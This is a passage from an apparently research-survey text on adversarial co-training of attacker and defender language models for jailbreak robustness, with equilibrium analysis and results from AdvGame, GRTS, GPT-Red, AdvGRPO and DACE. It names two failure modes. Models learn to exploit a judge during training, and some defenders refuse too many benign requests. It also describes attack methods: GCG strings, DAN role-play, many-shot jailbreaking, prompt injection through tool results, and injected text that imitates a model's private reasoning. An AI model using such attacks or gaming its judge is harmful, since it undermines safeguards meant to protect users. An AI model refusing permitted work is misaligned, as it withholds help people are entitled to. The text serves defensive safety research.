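AdvGame's attacker is a language model, but its training objective makes it choose by nearly the same formula. For a given seed, let ρ(*x*) be the probability that the attacker writes prompt *x*, and ρ_ref(*x*) the probability under the model it started from, called the reference model. Let *R*(*x*) be the average reward that the prompt earns against the defender. Training maximizes

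the average of *R*(*x*) − β log[ρ(*x*)/ρ_ref(*x*)] over prompts drawn from ρ.

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, known as a Kullback–Leibler or KL penalty. It keeps the attacker writing readable text. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one prompt to another can't improve the total, so *R*(*x*) − β log[ρ(*x*)/ρ_ref(*x*)] must be the same for every prompt. Solving for ρ gives

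ρ(*x*) = ρ_ref(*x*) exp(*R*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is quantal response with λ = 1/β, except that each prompt starts with a weight from the reference model instead of an equal one.

Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1, so λ is 10. An attacker with this λ would choose almost perfectly among eight gates, since it prefers an option worth 1 more by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. But prompts have much more unequal starting weights. Suppose an exploit is worth 1 more than ordinary prompts, but looks so strange that the reference model would write it with probability e^−20, or once in 485 million samples. The trained attacker would write it with probability of about e^−20 × e^10 = e^−10, or once in 22,000 samples. An outside attacker who searches for exploits, or copies this one from a forum, may try it immediately.

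How often the exploit appears in the attacker's output depends heavily on how much more reward it gets than ordinary prompts. AdvGame infers rewards from the judge's comparisons, on a scale where a difference of 1 means the judge prefers the better prompt 73% of the time. If the judge preferred the exploit to ordinary prompts 88% of the time, the difference would be 2, and the exploit would make up half of the attacker's output. In IPO-MD, another version of AdvGame, a prompt's payoff is its chance of winning a comparison. An exploit that always wins then has a payoff only 0.5 higher than equally matched ordinary prompts, so it would appear about once in 3.3 million samples.

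These are probabilities at the optimum, but the attacker first has to sample the exploit during training. A run has at most 1,000 steps, each with 32 seeds and two prompts per seed, for a maximum of 64,000 prompts. Unless rewards for similar prompts make the exploit more likely, the attacker will almost certainly never sample a prompt that starts with a probability of one in 485 million.

In work on security games, Tambe's group worried that real attackers would make worse choices than the model assumed, and that the defender could exploit their mistakes. Co-training has the reverse problem. The attacker used in training makes mistakes that always favor ordinary prose, and outside attackers may not share them.

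The defender also has a KL penalty, so its best response is a logit response too. Suppose its reference model answers a disguised request unsafely 70% of the time, and the reward is 1 higher for a safe answer than for an unsafe one. The optimal defender still answers unsafely about once in 9,400 tries. Paulus and colleagues prove that the game with both penalties has a unique Nash equilibrium. When payoffs are measured by the judge's rewards alone, that equilibrium is a logit equilibrium anchored to the two reference models, and it allows some unsafe answers.

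Their proof also treats the best defender as independent of the attacker, which holds only if the defender knows the original seed. They acknowledge that the equilibrium defender depends on the seed, while the trained defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Without the seed, the right answer to an ambiguous prompt depends on the attacker's strategy, so the two players' problems can't be solved separately.

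### AdvGame's training method and ablations

In each step the attacker writes two versions of a seed prompt, and the judge discards any that change its meaning. The defender answers each remaining prompt twice, and the judge picks the better answer. The judge then compares the two prompts using only the better answer to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly stronger defender than the current one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains each model to make its winning outputs more likely. The prompts and answers are generated with a running average of each model's recent weights instead of the latest weights. Each run had up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs.

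Paulus and colleagues removed these features one at a time, again on Qwen2.5 7B. The first three columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, for disguised requests from HarmBench and WildJailbreak and for the role-playing DAN ("do anything now") jailbreaks. Arena-Hard measures general helpfulness, and higher scores are better.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
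|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Attacker not trained to jailbreak | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| No running average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |

Training the attacker made less difference than how the judge compares answers or where the training text comes from. It halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but hardly changed the result on HarmBench. When the judge scored each answer separately, rewards during training were higher but the defender did worse on the tests, so the models had probably learned to exploit the judge. Developers may therefore improve safety more with a better judge than with a better attacker, at least when the tests consist of fixed prompts.

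### What attackers can do

Fixed prompts can't measure how a defender fares against attackers who adapt to it, so Paulus and colleagues ran four adaptive attacks using HarmBench requests. PAIR and TAP use a language model to refine readable prompts. AdvGame's own attacker had ten tries per request. GCG uses the defender's weights to search for a string of characters, usually meaningless to a reader, that makes the defender comply. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

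| Attack | Qwen: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 | 34.4 | 15.9 | 9.7 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

Against the readable attacks, AdvGame's Qwen defender does far better than Self-RedTeam's. Of PAIR, TAP and the defender's own training partner, the training partner is the most successful attacker, as expected near an equilibrium, though PAIR and TAP work differently enough that the comparison is loose. Against the Llama defender, TAP is more successful than the training partner.

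GCG succeeds against the Qwen defender 25.3% of the time, more than three times as often as PAIR, and AdvGame has no advantage over Self-RedTeam against this attack. The KL penalty makes GCG's strings so improbable that the training attacker would almost never write one. Paulus and colleagues deliberately target only natural-language attacks and suggest catching the rest with a filter that measures how unlikely a text is. That is reasonable for strings of nonsense, but the developer then has two defences to test, and an attacker can look for prompts that are strange enough to fool the model but ordinary enough to pass the filter.

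A defender can also resist unfamiliar attacks by refusing more requests. GCG had a 9.4% success rate against Llama trained with the GRPO version of AdvGame, but that model answered only 45.6% of disguised benign requests, compared with 98.8% for the original model.

The attacker can also fail to produce readable attacks. On Llama, full AdvGame lowered the success rate of the DAN jailbreaks only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Three other defences for a closely related Llama model kept the rate at 1% or less, although they all scored much lower on Arena-Hard. The training objective doesn't exclude role-play attacks like these, so the Llama attacker probably didn't explore them enough.

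The same weakness can make a defender refuse too much. After training with AdvGame, the share of disguised benign requests that Llama answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's larger drop to its attacker, which they consider weaker than Qwen's and less able to write innocent prompts that look like jailbreaks. The Llama defender therefore gets little practice in recognizing such prompts. The researchers suggest adding a varied set of them to the training data.

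## Populations of attackers and approximate equilibria

AdvGame's Llama defender trained against a single attacker and stayed weak in the areas that attacker explored too little. Several groups therefore train against many opponents, or keep old attacks in the training data after the attacker moves on to new ones. Even with perfect attackers, two models that each adapt only to the other's latest version can cycle through the same strategies, and a larger set of opponents helps with this too.

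### A game that never settles

Suppose a developer can build three defenders. Defender 1 fails only on attack 1, defender 2 only on attack 2, and defender 3 only on attack 3. Training starts with defender 1, so the attacker learns attack 1, which always succeeds against it. The developer switches to defender 2, which resists attack 1. The attacker then learns attack 2, the developer switches to defender 3, and the attacker learns attack 3. Defender 1 is now a best response again, so the cycle can repeat. The attack success rate is 100% each time the attacker moves and 0% each time the developer does.

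*Double oracle*, an algorithm that Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, avoids this cycle by keeping every strategy it finds. It starts with a small game, here defender 1 against attack 1, and computes the Nash equilibrium. It then uses an "oracle", a procedure that searches the full set of strategies, to find each side's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy. It adds these responses to the small game and solves it again. It stops when neither side can do better with a strategy from outside the small game.

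| Defenders in play | Attacks in play | Attack success at the small game's equilibrium | Best success of any attack against that defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 0% | 100% (attack 2) |
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 0% | 100% (attack 3) |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 33% | 33% |

At the end, each side chooses evenly among its three strategies, and no attack succeeds more than a third of the time. This guarantee applies only to the mixture, because any one of the three defenders, released alone, fails every time against an attacker who knows which one it is. Before the end, the small game twice gives a misleading attack success rate of 0%, when an attack outside the game would always succeed.

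The example assumes that every defender has a complete blind spot. If a fourth defender lets each attack through 10% of the time, alternating training never picks it, because defender 2 does better against attack 1 alone. But against an even mixture of all three attacks, the fourth defender fails 10% of the time and the others fail 33% of the time. Double oracle therefore adds it once the population includes all three attacks, and using it alone is then the best defence. Probably the best reason to train a language model against a population of attackers is that the developer may end up with one model that handles the whole population, and can release it without randomizing.

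### Approximate best responses

In a finite game, double oracle always finishes, because every round before the last adds at least one new strategy. However, *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that the number of rounds can grow exponentially. Even in the simple cycling game, with a thousand attacks and a thousand defenders that each fail on one of them, double oracle would have to find all two thousand strategies.

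The best-response oracle is a bigger obstacle. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) points out that a strategy set can be finite, as the convergence proof requires, and still be far too large to search for best responses, so it trains them by reinforcement learning instead. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, made this a general method. In PSRO, each strategy in the small game is a trained model, and each round trains a new model against the opponent's current mixture.

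*Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) describes two drawbacks of this approach. Each new model has to play against the opposing population to fill in the table of payoffs. If each side has 15 models and adds one, there are 31 new pairings to play. Reinforcement learning may also fail to find a good best response, especially in complex tasks. According to *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), the algorithm ends at an approximate equilibrium of the strategies it has found when the oracle is approximate. In the example, if training failed to discover attack 3, the algorithm would stop with a 0% attack success rate and a defender that attack 3 always beats.

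Two definitions help to measure how far a result is from equilibrium. In an *ε-equilibrium*, neither player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone. The *exploitability* of a defender *d* is the amount by which its worst case falls short of the value *v* of the game:

exploitability of *d* = *v* − min over *a* of *V*(*a*, *d*).

In the game with three defenders, the best mixture has an exploitability of zero. Defender 1 alone has an exploitability of 67 percentage points, because its worst-case failure rate is 100%, compared with 33% for the mixture.

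Self-RedTeam's safety theorem holds in a weaker form at an ε-equilibrium. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which scores at least 0, so its average score must be at least −ε. The attacker could switch to sending any single prompt, so the defender's expected score on that prompt must be at least −2ε. If the best safe answer is a refusal worth 0, the defender may therefore answer unsafely with probability up to 2ε, or one answer in ten when ε = 0.05.

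Nobody can compute the minimum over all attackers for a language model. A developer can instead freeze the defender, train a new attacker against it, and measure how often that attacker succeeds. The worst case is at least this bad, and may be worse if the new attacker missed stronger attacks.

### Averages and checkpoints

Most convergence results for repeated play in zero-sum games concern averages. In *fictitious play*, for example, each side responds to the opponent's average past behaviour instead of its latest move. These averages converge to a Nash equilibrium in finite zero-sum games, but the latest choices may keep changing forever.

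A broader result covers *no-regret* learners, which in the long run do at least as well on average as the best fixed strategy would have done against the same opponents. If both sides learn this way, their record of joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. In this probability distribution over pairs of strategies, neither player would gain by committing to one fixed strategy before the draw while the other keeps following the distribution. In a zero-sum game, each side's average play is then close to a Nash strategy. This need not be true in a general-sum game such as AdvGame.

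Alternating best responses don't even meet the no-regret condition. Over a full cycle of the example, counting the result after each move, the developer's defenders fail half the time, but any one of them would have failed only a third of the time if the developer had kept it throughout.

Developers usually release the last checkpoint, the weights at the end of training, but results about averages don't apply to it. To use those results, a developer would have to keep many checkpoints and serve a random one, which does little against attackers who can retry. The results of Fiez and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues do apply to the last checkpoint, but they describe where gradient training can settle only in a local sense. Penalties for drifting from a reference model, like AdvGame's, can make the latest strategy converge under suitable updates, but to the equilibrium of the penalized game,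 which allows some unsafe answers.

### GRTS, an early population of language models

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies PSRO to red-teaming with 3-billion-parameter models. Its system, GRTS, keeps one population of attackers and one of defenders. Each conversation has three rounds. The first attack comes from an existing dataset, and the attacking model writes the rest. A toxicity model scores every answer and gives harmful ones positive scores. The attacker's reward is this score plus a bonus for variety, and the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's. Training one best response takes about 20,000 conversations.

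A comparison of GRTS with ordinary training shows how misleading a score against the training opponent can be. A defender trained against a single fixed attacker gave answers with an average toxicity of −9.65 against that attacker, but +7.43 against the attackers from GRTS. Similarly, an attacker trained against one fixed defender averaged +10.02 against that defender, but −6.90 against the GRTS defenders. Training against a fixed defender also made attacks repetitive. In one example, 55% of the attacker's questions were about stealing and 23% were about killing.

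GRTS is also unusual in reporting exploitability, the sum of both sides' possible gains. It fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 toxicity points over 15 iterations. But Ma and colleagues calculate it from the payoffs between models in the two populations, so it can be zero while an attack outside the population always succeeds, as happened twice in the example with three defenders. Within the populations, attacks still succeeded about 10% of the time at the end.

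The convergence proof relies on a version of fictitious play that requires each new model to come ever closer to a true best response, which reinforcement learning can't guarantee. The output is a mixture of models, so even a perfect run would not guarantee that the last defender is safe.

### GPT-Red and its many defenders

OpenAI used a population of defenders for a different purpose, to train one versatile attacker. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders that resisted different attacks gave it an incentive to find each one's particular weakness. In one test, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted them to their targets.

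GPT-Red trains mostly on prompt injection. In a typical task, it may edit one tool result or a few files that the defender will read, such as an email or a web page. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final one. Automatic checks give it no reward for edits that a real outsider could not make. The defenders earn reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. OpenAI started the attacker from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power to train it as it used for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

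OpenAI compared self-play with training against frozen attackers. Self-play improved the defender faster and made it more robust on held-out tests, even when the frozen attacker could test its drafts. The researchers also matched attackers and defenders from different points in training. Later attackers did better against nearly all defenders, early and late. This is evidence against the kind of cycle seen in the three-defender game, where the attacker abandons an old attack when it learns a new one.

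OpenAI then hardened GPT-5.6 using attacks generated by GPT-Red. The researchers ranked these attacks by success rate, then trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset in each area and all agentic coding tasks. Final robustness on these held-out tests was between 50% and 89%, though labeling errors make 100% unreachable on some of them.

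The gains on particular attacks were larger. GPT-Red had learned to imitate the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender mistakes the attacker's instruction for its own thought. In a test of such attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. When the researchers ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 on scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This test is more demanding than replaying old attacks, because GPT-Red could try drafts on the new model and revise them. But GPT-Red had been trained against earlier defenders, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers alongside its future models, which could test this possibility.

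### A strong attacker at the start

Bullwinkel and colleagues' system, AdvGRPO, has one attacker and one defender, but they train the attacker alone first. Otherwise the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, and the defender then has little left to learn from. After that, training alternates between the two models every 10 steps. In the run they show, rewards fluctuated for about 500 steps before settling.

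Experiments with and without the head start used three random seeds and a fixed budget of 300 steps. On average, 21.8% of disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak succeeded with the head start, compared with 32.1% without it. The standard deviations between seeds were 5.4 and 16.9 points, respectively. The last checkpoint of a single run can therefore be much better or worse than the method's average.

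A stronger attacker also produced a better defender. Training a 7-billion-parameter defender against a 14-billion-parameter attacker instead of a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%. The success rate of DAN jailbreaks fell only from 25.7% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the attacker's narrow range explains this weakness.

### Collapse and forgetting in DACE

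*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) builds on MAGIC and formally defines two ways co-training can go wrong. The definitions use a grid that sorts attacks by 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, such as slang, role-play or a false claim of authority.

*Strategy collapse* occurs when the attacker concentrates on a few of the 120 cells. If *pᵢ* is the share of attacks in cell *i*, the measure is the entropy of these shares divided by its maximum:

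−(the sum of *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*) / log 120.

This measure is 1 when attacks are spread evenly across cells and 0 when they all fall in one cell. Collapse means the measure drops below a chosen threshold.

*Adversarial forgetting* concerns old attacks. For the attacks that succeeded at an earlier step *t₀*, Yu and colleagues take

the average of (success rate now − success rate at *t₀*),

and say that the defender has forgotten if this exceeds a tolerance. The definition has a flaw. The attacks in question had already succeeded at *t₀*, so their success rate has little room to rise. In the cycling example, defender 1 fails on attack 1 every time, then the developer replaces it, and later it returns and fails every time again. The difference is 100% − 100% = 0, so the formula finds no forgetting. A better comparison would use the lowest success rate the defender had reached since *t₀*. Their experiments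 avoid the problem by simply measuring how often old attacks beat the final defender.

DACE adds a remedy for each failure. To counter collapse, it gives the attacker a bonus for using neglected cells. The bonus is how much the attack increases the entropy of the attack archive, divided by the largest increase that an attack in any cell could have produced. An attack in the emptiest cell earns the full bonus, and one in an overused cell earns nothing. Failed attacks earn half as much as successful ones.

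Against forgetting, the defender trains on batches of 64 new attacks and 32 old ones from a replay pool. The pool records how often each attack has succeeded (*s*) and failed (*f*) in replays, starting from *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, and estimates its chance of success as

(1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*).

A new attack therefore starts at 2/3. One failed replay lowers the estimate to 1/2 and a second lowers it to 2/5, which is below the removal limit of 0.45, so a single lucky refusal doesn't discard the attack. The counts also shrink by a tenth each round, because the defender keeps changing and old results become less informative. The software draws a random value from each attack's probability distribution and replays the attacks with the highest values, so it favours dangerous attacks but sometimes rechecks uncertain ones.

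The table shows the results when Yu and colleagues removed either remedy. The replay column shows how often attacks archived around step 100 of each run succeeded against that run's final defender.

| Version | Grid cells covered at step 300 | Old attacks that still succeeded | WildJailbreak requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 100% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| No diversity bonus | 34.7% | 9.4% | 15.0% |
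| No replay pool | 99.1% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

Each remedy mainly affects the failure it was designed for. A varied attacker did not stop the defender from forgetting, and replay did not make the attacker explore. These results come from single runs, each replaying its own old attacks, but the differences are large. Giving MAGIC's attacker the grid without the bonus lowered the success rate on WildJailbreak only from 19.8% to 19.3%.

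The size of DACE's overall advantage over MAGIC depends on the judge. On WildJailbreak with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack success rate was 19.8% against MAGIC and 6.8% against DACE when judged by Qwen3Guard, which also supplied the training rewards. With WildGuard as the judge, the rates were 46.7% and 25.7%. With GPT-4o, they were nearly equal, at 26.2% and 25.7%. DACE did clearly better against automated attacks, even with GPT-4o as the judge. PAIR's success rate was 25.3% against MAGIC and 17.8% against DACE, and AutoDAN-Turbo's was 54.7% against MAGIC and 42.8% against DACE.

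Covering all 120 cells also leaves large gaps. One attack is enough to fill a cell, and the grid describes only single-prompt attacks. X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks still succeeded on 79.1% of requests, compared with 85.4% against MAGIC.

### Evidence in place of exploitability

These four systems rely on different evidence that their defenders can withstand attackers.

| System | Main evidence | Attacks on the final defender |
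|---|---|---|
| GRTS | Payoffs between members of the two populations | Attackers from the population |
| GPT-Red | Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | GPT-Red, able to revise its drafts |
| AdvGRPO | Settled rewards and benchmark scores | Fixed benchmark prompts |
| DACE | Grid coverage, replayed attacks and contests between checkpoints | Attackers from DACE and MAGIC, and automated search methods |

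None of these tests trains a new attacker against the finished defender, which would be the closest practical substitute for measuring exploitability.

Yu and colleagues come close by exchanging attackers between systems. On 600 harmful requests, MAGIC's defender was beaten 3.8% of the time by MAGIC's own final attacker and 16.3% of the time by DACE's. Testing the defender only against its training partner therefore made it look much more robust than it was. MAGIC's attacker had also become worse in general. It succeeded an average of 14.3% of the time against four other models, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker and 67.7% for DACE's.

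DACE's own pair shows a smaller gap in the same direction. Its final attacker succeeded against its defender 5.3% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the untrained attacker. Yu and colleagues attribute the low rate to a strong defender, and the attacker's success elsewhere supports this explanation. The test may also understate this attacker's strength, since all the attackers used MAGIC's prompt rather than the one this attacker trained with. Even so, this pair does not seem to have reached an equilibrium either.

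In the contests between DACE's checkpoints, each later attacker or defender did better against a given opponent. Matched pairs stayed between 1.6% and 3.4% attack success. This is good evidence that DACE did not cycle among the attacks it had found, but it provides little information about attacks that neither side had discovered.

A developer could add the missing test by freezing the model it intends to release and training several new attackers against it from different starting points. A judge that played no part in training should score them, and the highest score is the best available estimate of the worst case. This costs little for models with a few billion parameters but would be a major expense at the scale of GPT-Red. If a new attacker succeeds, the developer can add it to the population and train the defender again, which amounts to another round of double oracle. If they all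 fail, the defender may be robust, or the attackers may have explored too little.

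## What equilibrium guarantees say about open-ended attack spaces

A true equilibrium's guarantee covers every attack in the game, whereas tests with newly trained attackers can miss weaknesses. But the game might have no equilibrium, there might be too many attacks to search, or new attacks might become possible after training ends. The first is rarely a problem for language models, but the other two are.

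### Existence in infinite games

Von Neumann's theorem covers finite games. In 1952, Irving Glicksberg extended it to infinite games with continuous payoffs, provided each side's strategies form a compact set (for lists of numbers, one that is closed and bounded). *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) builds on this result.

Without such conditions, an equilibrium may not exist. In the standard example, two players each name a positive integer and the larger number wins. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, explains why randomizing doesn't help. A player's probabilities over the integers must add up to 1, so almost none of the probability lies beyond some large number. An opponent who knows the probabilities can name that number and win almost every time. This is true whichever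 player commits first, so the game has no value.

*Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) proved that an infinite game in which every outcome is a win or a loss has a value unless its payoff table contains ever larger pieces of the larger-number game. Holzman later proved that a game and all its subgames have values exactly when none of them is a copy of the full larger-number game.

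Suppose a defended model resists attacks up to the conversation length it trained on and fails on anything longer. If conversations had no length limit, the developer and the attacker would be playing the larger-number game, with length as the number. Real products do have a limit, *K*, so a developer that trains at length *K* never loses and the game has an equilibrium. But if an update raises the limit to *K* + 1, the same model loses every time to an attacker who uses the extra length. This is an extreme version of a real problem. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Majumdar and Chavan give as an example, fills a long context window with demonstrations that steer the model towards forbidden answers, and shorter windows leave less room for them.

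Prompts of bounded length form a finite set, so the harder problem is searching it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts even at a length of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27.

### What an equilibrium of a restricted game leaves out

Training can only compare strategies that it finds. Let *A*′ be the attacks it has found, and suppose that (*aₑ*, *dₑ*) is an ε-equilibrium of the game restricted to them. For the attacker, this means

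*V*(*a*, *dₑ*) ≥ *V*(*aₑ*, *dₑ*) − ε for every *a* in *A*′.

If an attack *x* is outside *A*′, none of these inequalities involves *V*(*x*, *dₑ*). That payoff could be the worst in the game, and (*aₑ*, *dₑ*) would still be an ε-equilibrium of the restricted game, even with ε = 0.

The guarantee extends to outside attacks that closely resemble those in *A*′. If every outside attack has a counterpart in *A*′ against which the defender's score differs by at most δ, no outside attack can push the score below *V*(*aₑ*, *dₑ*) − ε − δ. In compact games with continuous payoffs, a finite set of strategies can make δ as small as one likes. But for a language model, a slight rewording of a prompt can turn a refusal into a full answer, so δ may be as large as the whole range of scores.

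Double oracle can also certify its result, and Adam and colleagues proved that it works for compact continuous games. In each round, it computes how well the current defence does against the strongest attacker, and how well the best defender could do against the current attack. The value of the full game lies between these two numbers, so the algorithm can stop when they are within ε of each other. Both numbers require best responses from the full sets of strategies. If a trained attacker misses the best attack, the lower number is too high, and the result looks closer to equilibrium than it is.

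Researchers have measured this error in poker. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, so the leading programs of the 2010s solved a smaller game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they translated each real situation into the nearest one in the smaller game. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested four such programs against an opponent that knew each program's strategy and looked only one action ahead. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

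Losses are given in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where a big blind is a forced bet at the start of the hand. In the 2016 competition, the top three programs finished less than 24 apart, and two of them were among the four tested. Against the new opponent, all four lost more than 3,000, while a player who folds every hand loses only 750.

Most of these losses came from grouping the cards. A fifth program shows the effect of missing moves. It distinguished every card but considered only four actions (fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and bet everything). The program could lose at most 90 against an opponent limited to the same four actions, but it lost at least 2,403 when the opponent could choose among 56 bet sizes.

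When the simple opponent used only the four actions, it lost 536 a hand to this program, although a perfect opponent would have won 90. A developer who saw only that test would have thought the program safe even within its own restricted game. The competition results were also a poor guide to exploitability. Slumbot beat Act1 in direct play but lost more to the simple opponent than Act1 did.

### Finding and repairing every attack

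A developer that cannot search all attacks in advance can keep looking for them and repairing the model. Besides their investment game, Majumdar and Chavan prove several theorems about when this process succeeds. The simplest is about a fixed set of *N* attacks and has three assumptions:

1. In every round, testing finds each open attack with probability at least ε, whatever has happened before.
2. The developer repairs every attack it finds by the next round.
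3. No later update undoes a repair.

Each attack then survives a round with probability at most 1 − ε, and *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)*ᵗ*. The chance that at least one attack survives is no more than the sum of these probabilities, so

P(some attack is still open after *t* rounds) ≤ *N*(1 − ε)*ᵗ*.

Running ln(*N*/δ)/ε rounds is enough to bring this below δ. With 10,000 attacks, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 (99% confidence), that is about 13,800 rounds.

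The number of attacks, *N*, affects the number of rounds both directly and through ε, which usually depends on *N*. With ε fixed, ten times as many attacks would add only about 2,300 rounds, whereas halving ε would double the total. When all *N* attacks are open, testing must find at least ε*N* of them per round on average, which is ten in this example. A process that can report at most *k* attacks per round therefore can't have an ε above *k*/*N*.

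If only one in 10^1000 of the 10^5000 prompts works as an attack, there are still 10^4000 attacks. Even with a million of them reported each round, ε would be at most 10^−3994. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee would take an impossible number of rounds to reach.

Repairs that cover whole families of attacks help much more. Suppose each round draws one of *N* attacks at random, and each repair covers only the attack drawn. When *k* attacks remain open, a draw hits one of them with probability *k*/*N*, so the next repair takes *N*/*k* rounds on average. Adding up these waiting times gives

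*N* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*),

or about 97,900 rounds for 10,000 attacks. If the attacks fall into 100 families of equal size and each repair covers a family, the same formula with 100 in place of *N* gives about 519 rounds. Imperfect repairs are tolerable too. If a repair clears its family only half the time, and a failed one does no damage, the expected number of rounds doubles. But a family that testing encounters once in a million rounds still takes about a million rounds to find, however many attacks its repair would cover.

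Testing may also find a given attack less and less often. Majumdar and Chavan show that the attack is still certain to be repaired eventually if the probabilities of finding it in successive rounds add up to infinity. For example, if testing finds an open attack with probability 1/*t* in round *t*, starting with round 2, the attack remains open through round *n* with probability 1/*n*, which approaches zero. If the probability is 1/*t*² instead, the attack has a 50% chance of never being found. The probability of finding an attack could fall this quickly if the attacker used in training settles on a few styles and rarely tries others.

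### Attacks that arrive while the developer is repairing

New tools, longer contexts and new kinds of input, such as images, give attackers new moves. Majumdar and Chavan prove a weaker theorem for this case. If testing has a fixed positive chance of finding each attack in every round once that attack becomes possible, and repairs hold, then with probability 1 the developer eventually covers every attack. The theorem doesn't give a time by which the developer has covered them all.

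Suppose new features add ten attacks per round, and testing finds each open attack with probability 0.001 per round. An attack then stays open for 1,000 rounds on average, so in the long run about 10,000 are open at any time. An outside attacker needs only one of these, even though the developer eventually repairs them all.

The third assumption, that repairs hold, is also doubtful. DACE's defender, for example, forgot many old attacks when training did not replay them. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that measured robustness improved from one model to the next and then fell at a minor release. Even rare lapses prevent the developer from finishing. If each repair has a one-in-10,000 chance of lapsing in a round, and testing finds each open attack with probability 0.001, the share of attacks open in the long run is

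0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.001), or about 9%.

With 10,000 attacks, about 900 would be open at any time, although the theorem with perfect retention promised complete coverage after some 13,800 rounds.

Majumdar and Chavan recommend that developers keep a growing list of attacks that every new version must block, along with harmless prompts that it must let through. Their prototype uses the proof language Lean and can verify that old repairs still work on the listed prompts. Showing that a model blocks a whole family of attacks would need a separate argument. If the model samples its answers, a single successful retest is also not enough to establish that a repair works.

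### Incompleteness and undecidability

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns a checker that accepts only statements whose proofs it can verify.

1. Take a forbidden prompt *x* and the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one with harmless text. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many of them.
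2. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for some *x*. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found such an *x*, and output it.
3. That program has to store *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, plus a fixed set of instructions. For large *n*, it is shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the statement it has just verified.

For large *n*, the checker can therefore never verify the statement, even when it is true. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow, because the unprovable statement concerns the length of the programs that output *x*, not whether *x* is harmful. A filter can block *x* without determining how long those programs are, and a filter that blocks everything blocks every adversarial prompt.

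Vassilev extends the theorem to finite context windows, but in one of the proof's two cases, the statement the checker cannot verify is false rather than true and unprovable. For a finite window, a complete list of forbidden prompts would also be a perfect filter, although nobody could write it.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more careful account of what filters can't do. Suppose a model can output any finite text and a policy forbids some of those texts. A computable filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one exactly when the policy is *decidable*, which means that some algorithm always gives the right verdict. If a filter made only finitely many mistakes, adding a table of corrections would turn it into an algorithm that decides the policy. For an undecidable policy, every computable filter therefore makes infinitely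 many mistakes, and one that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

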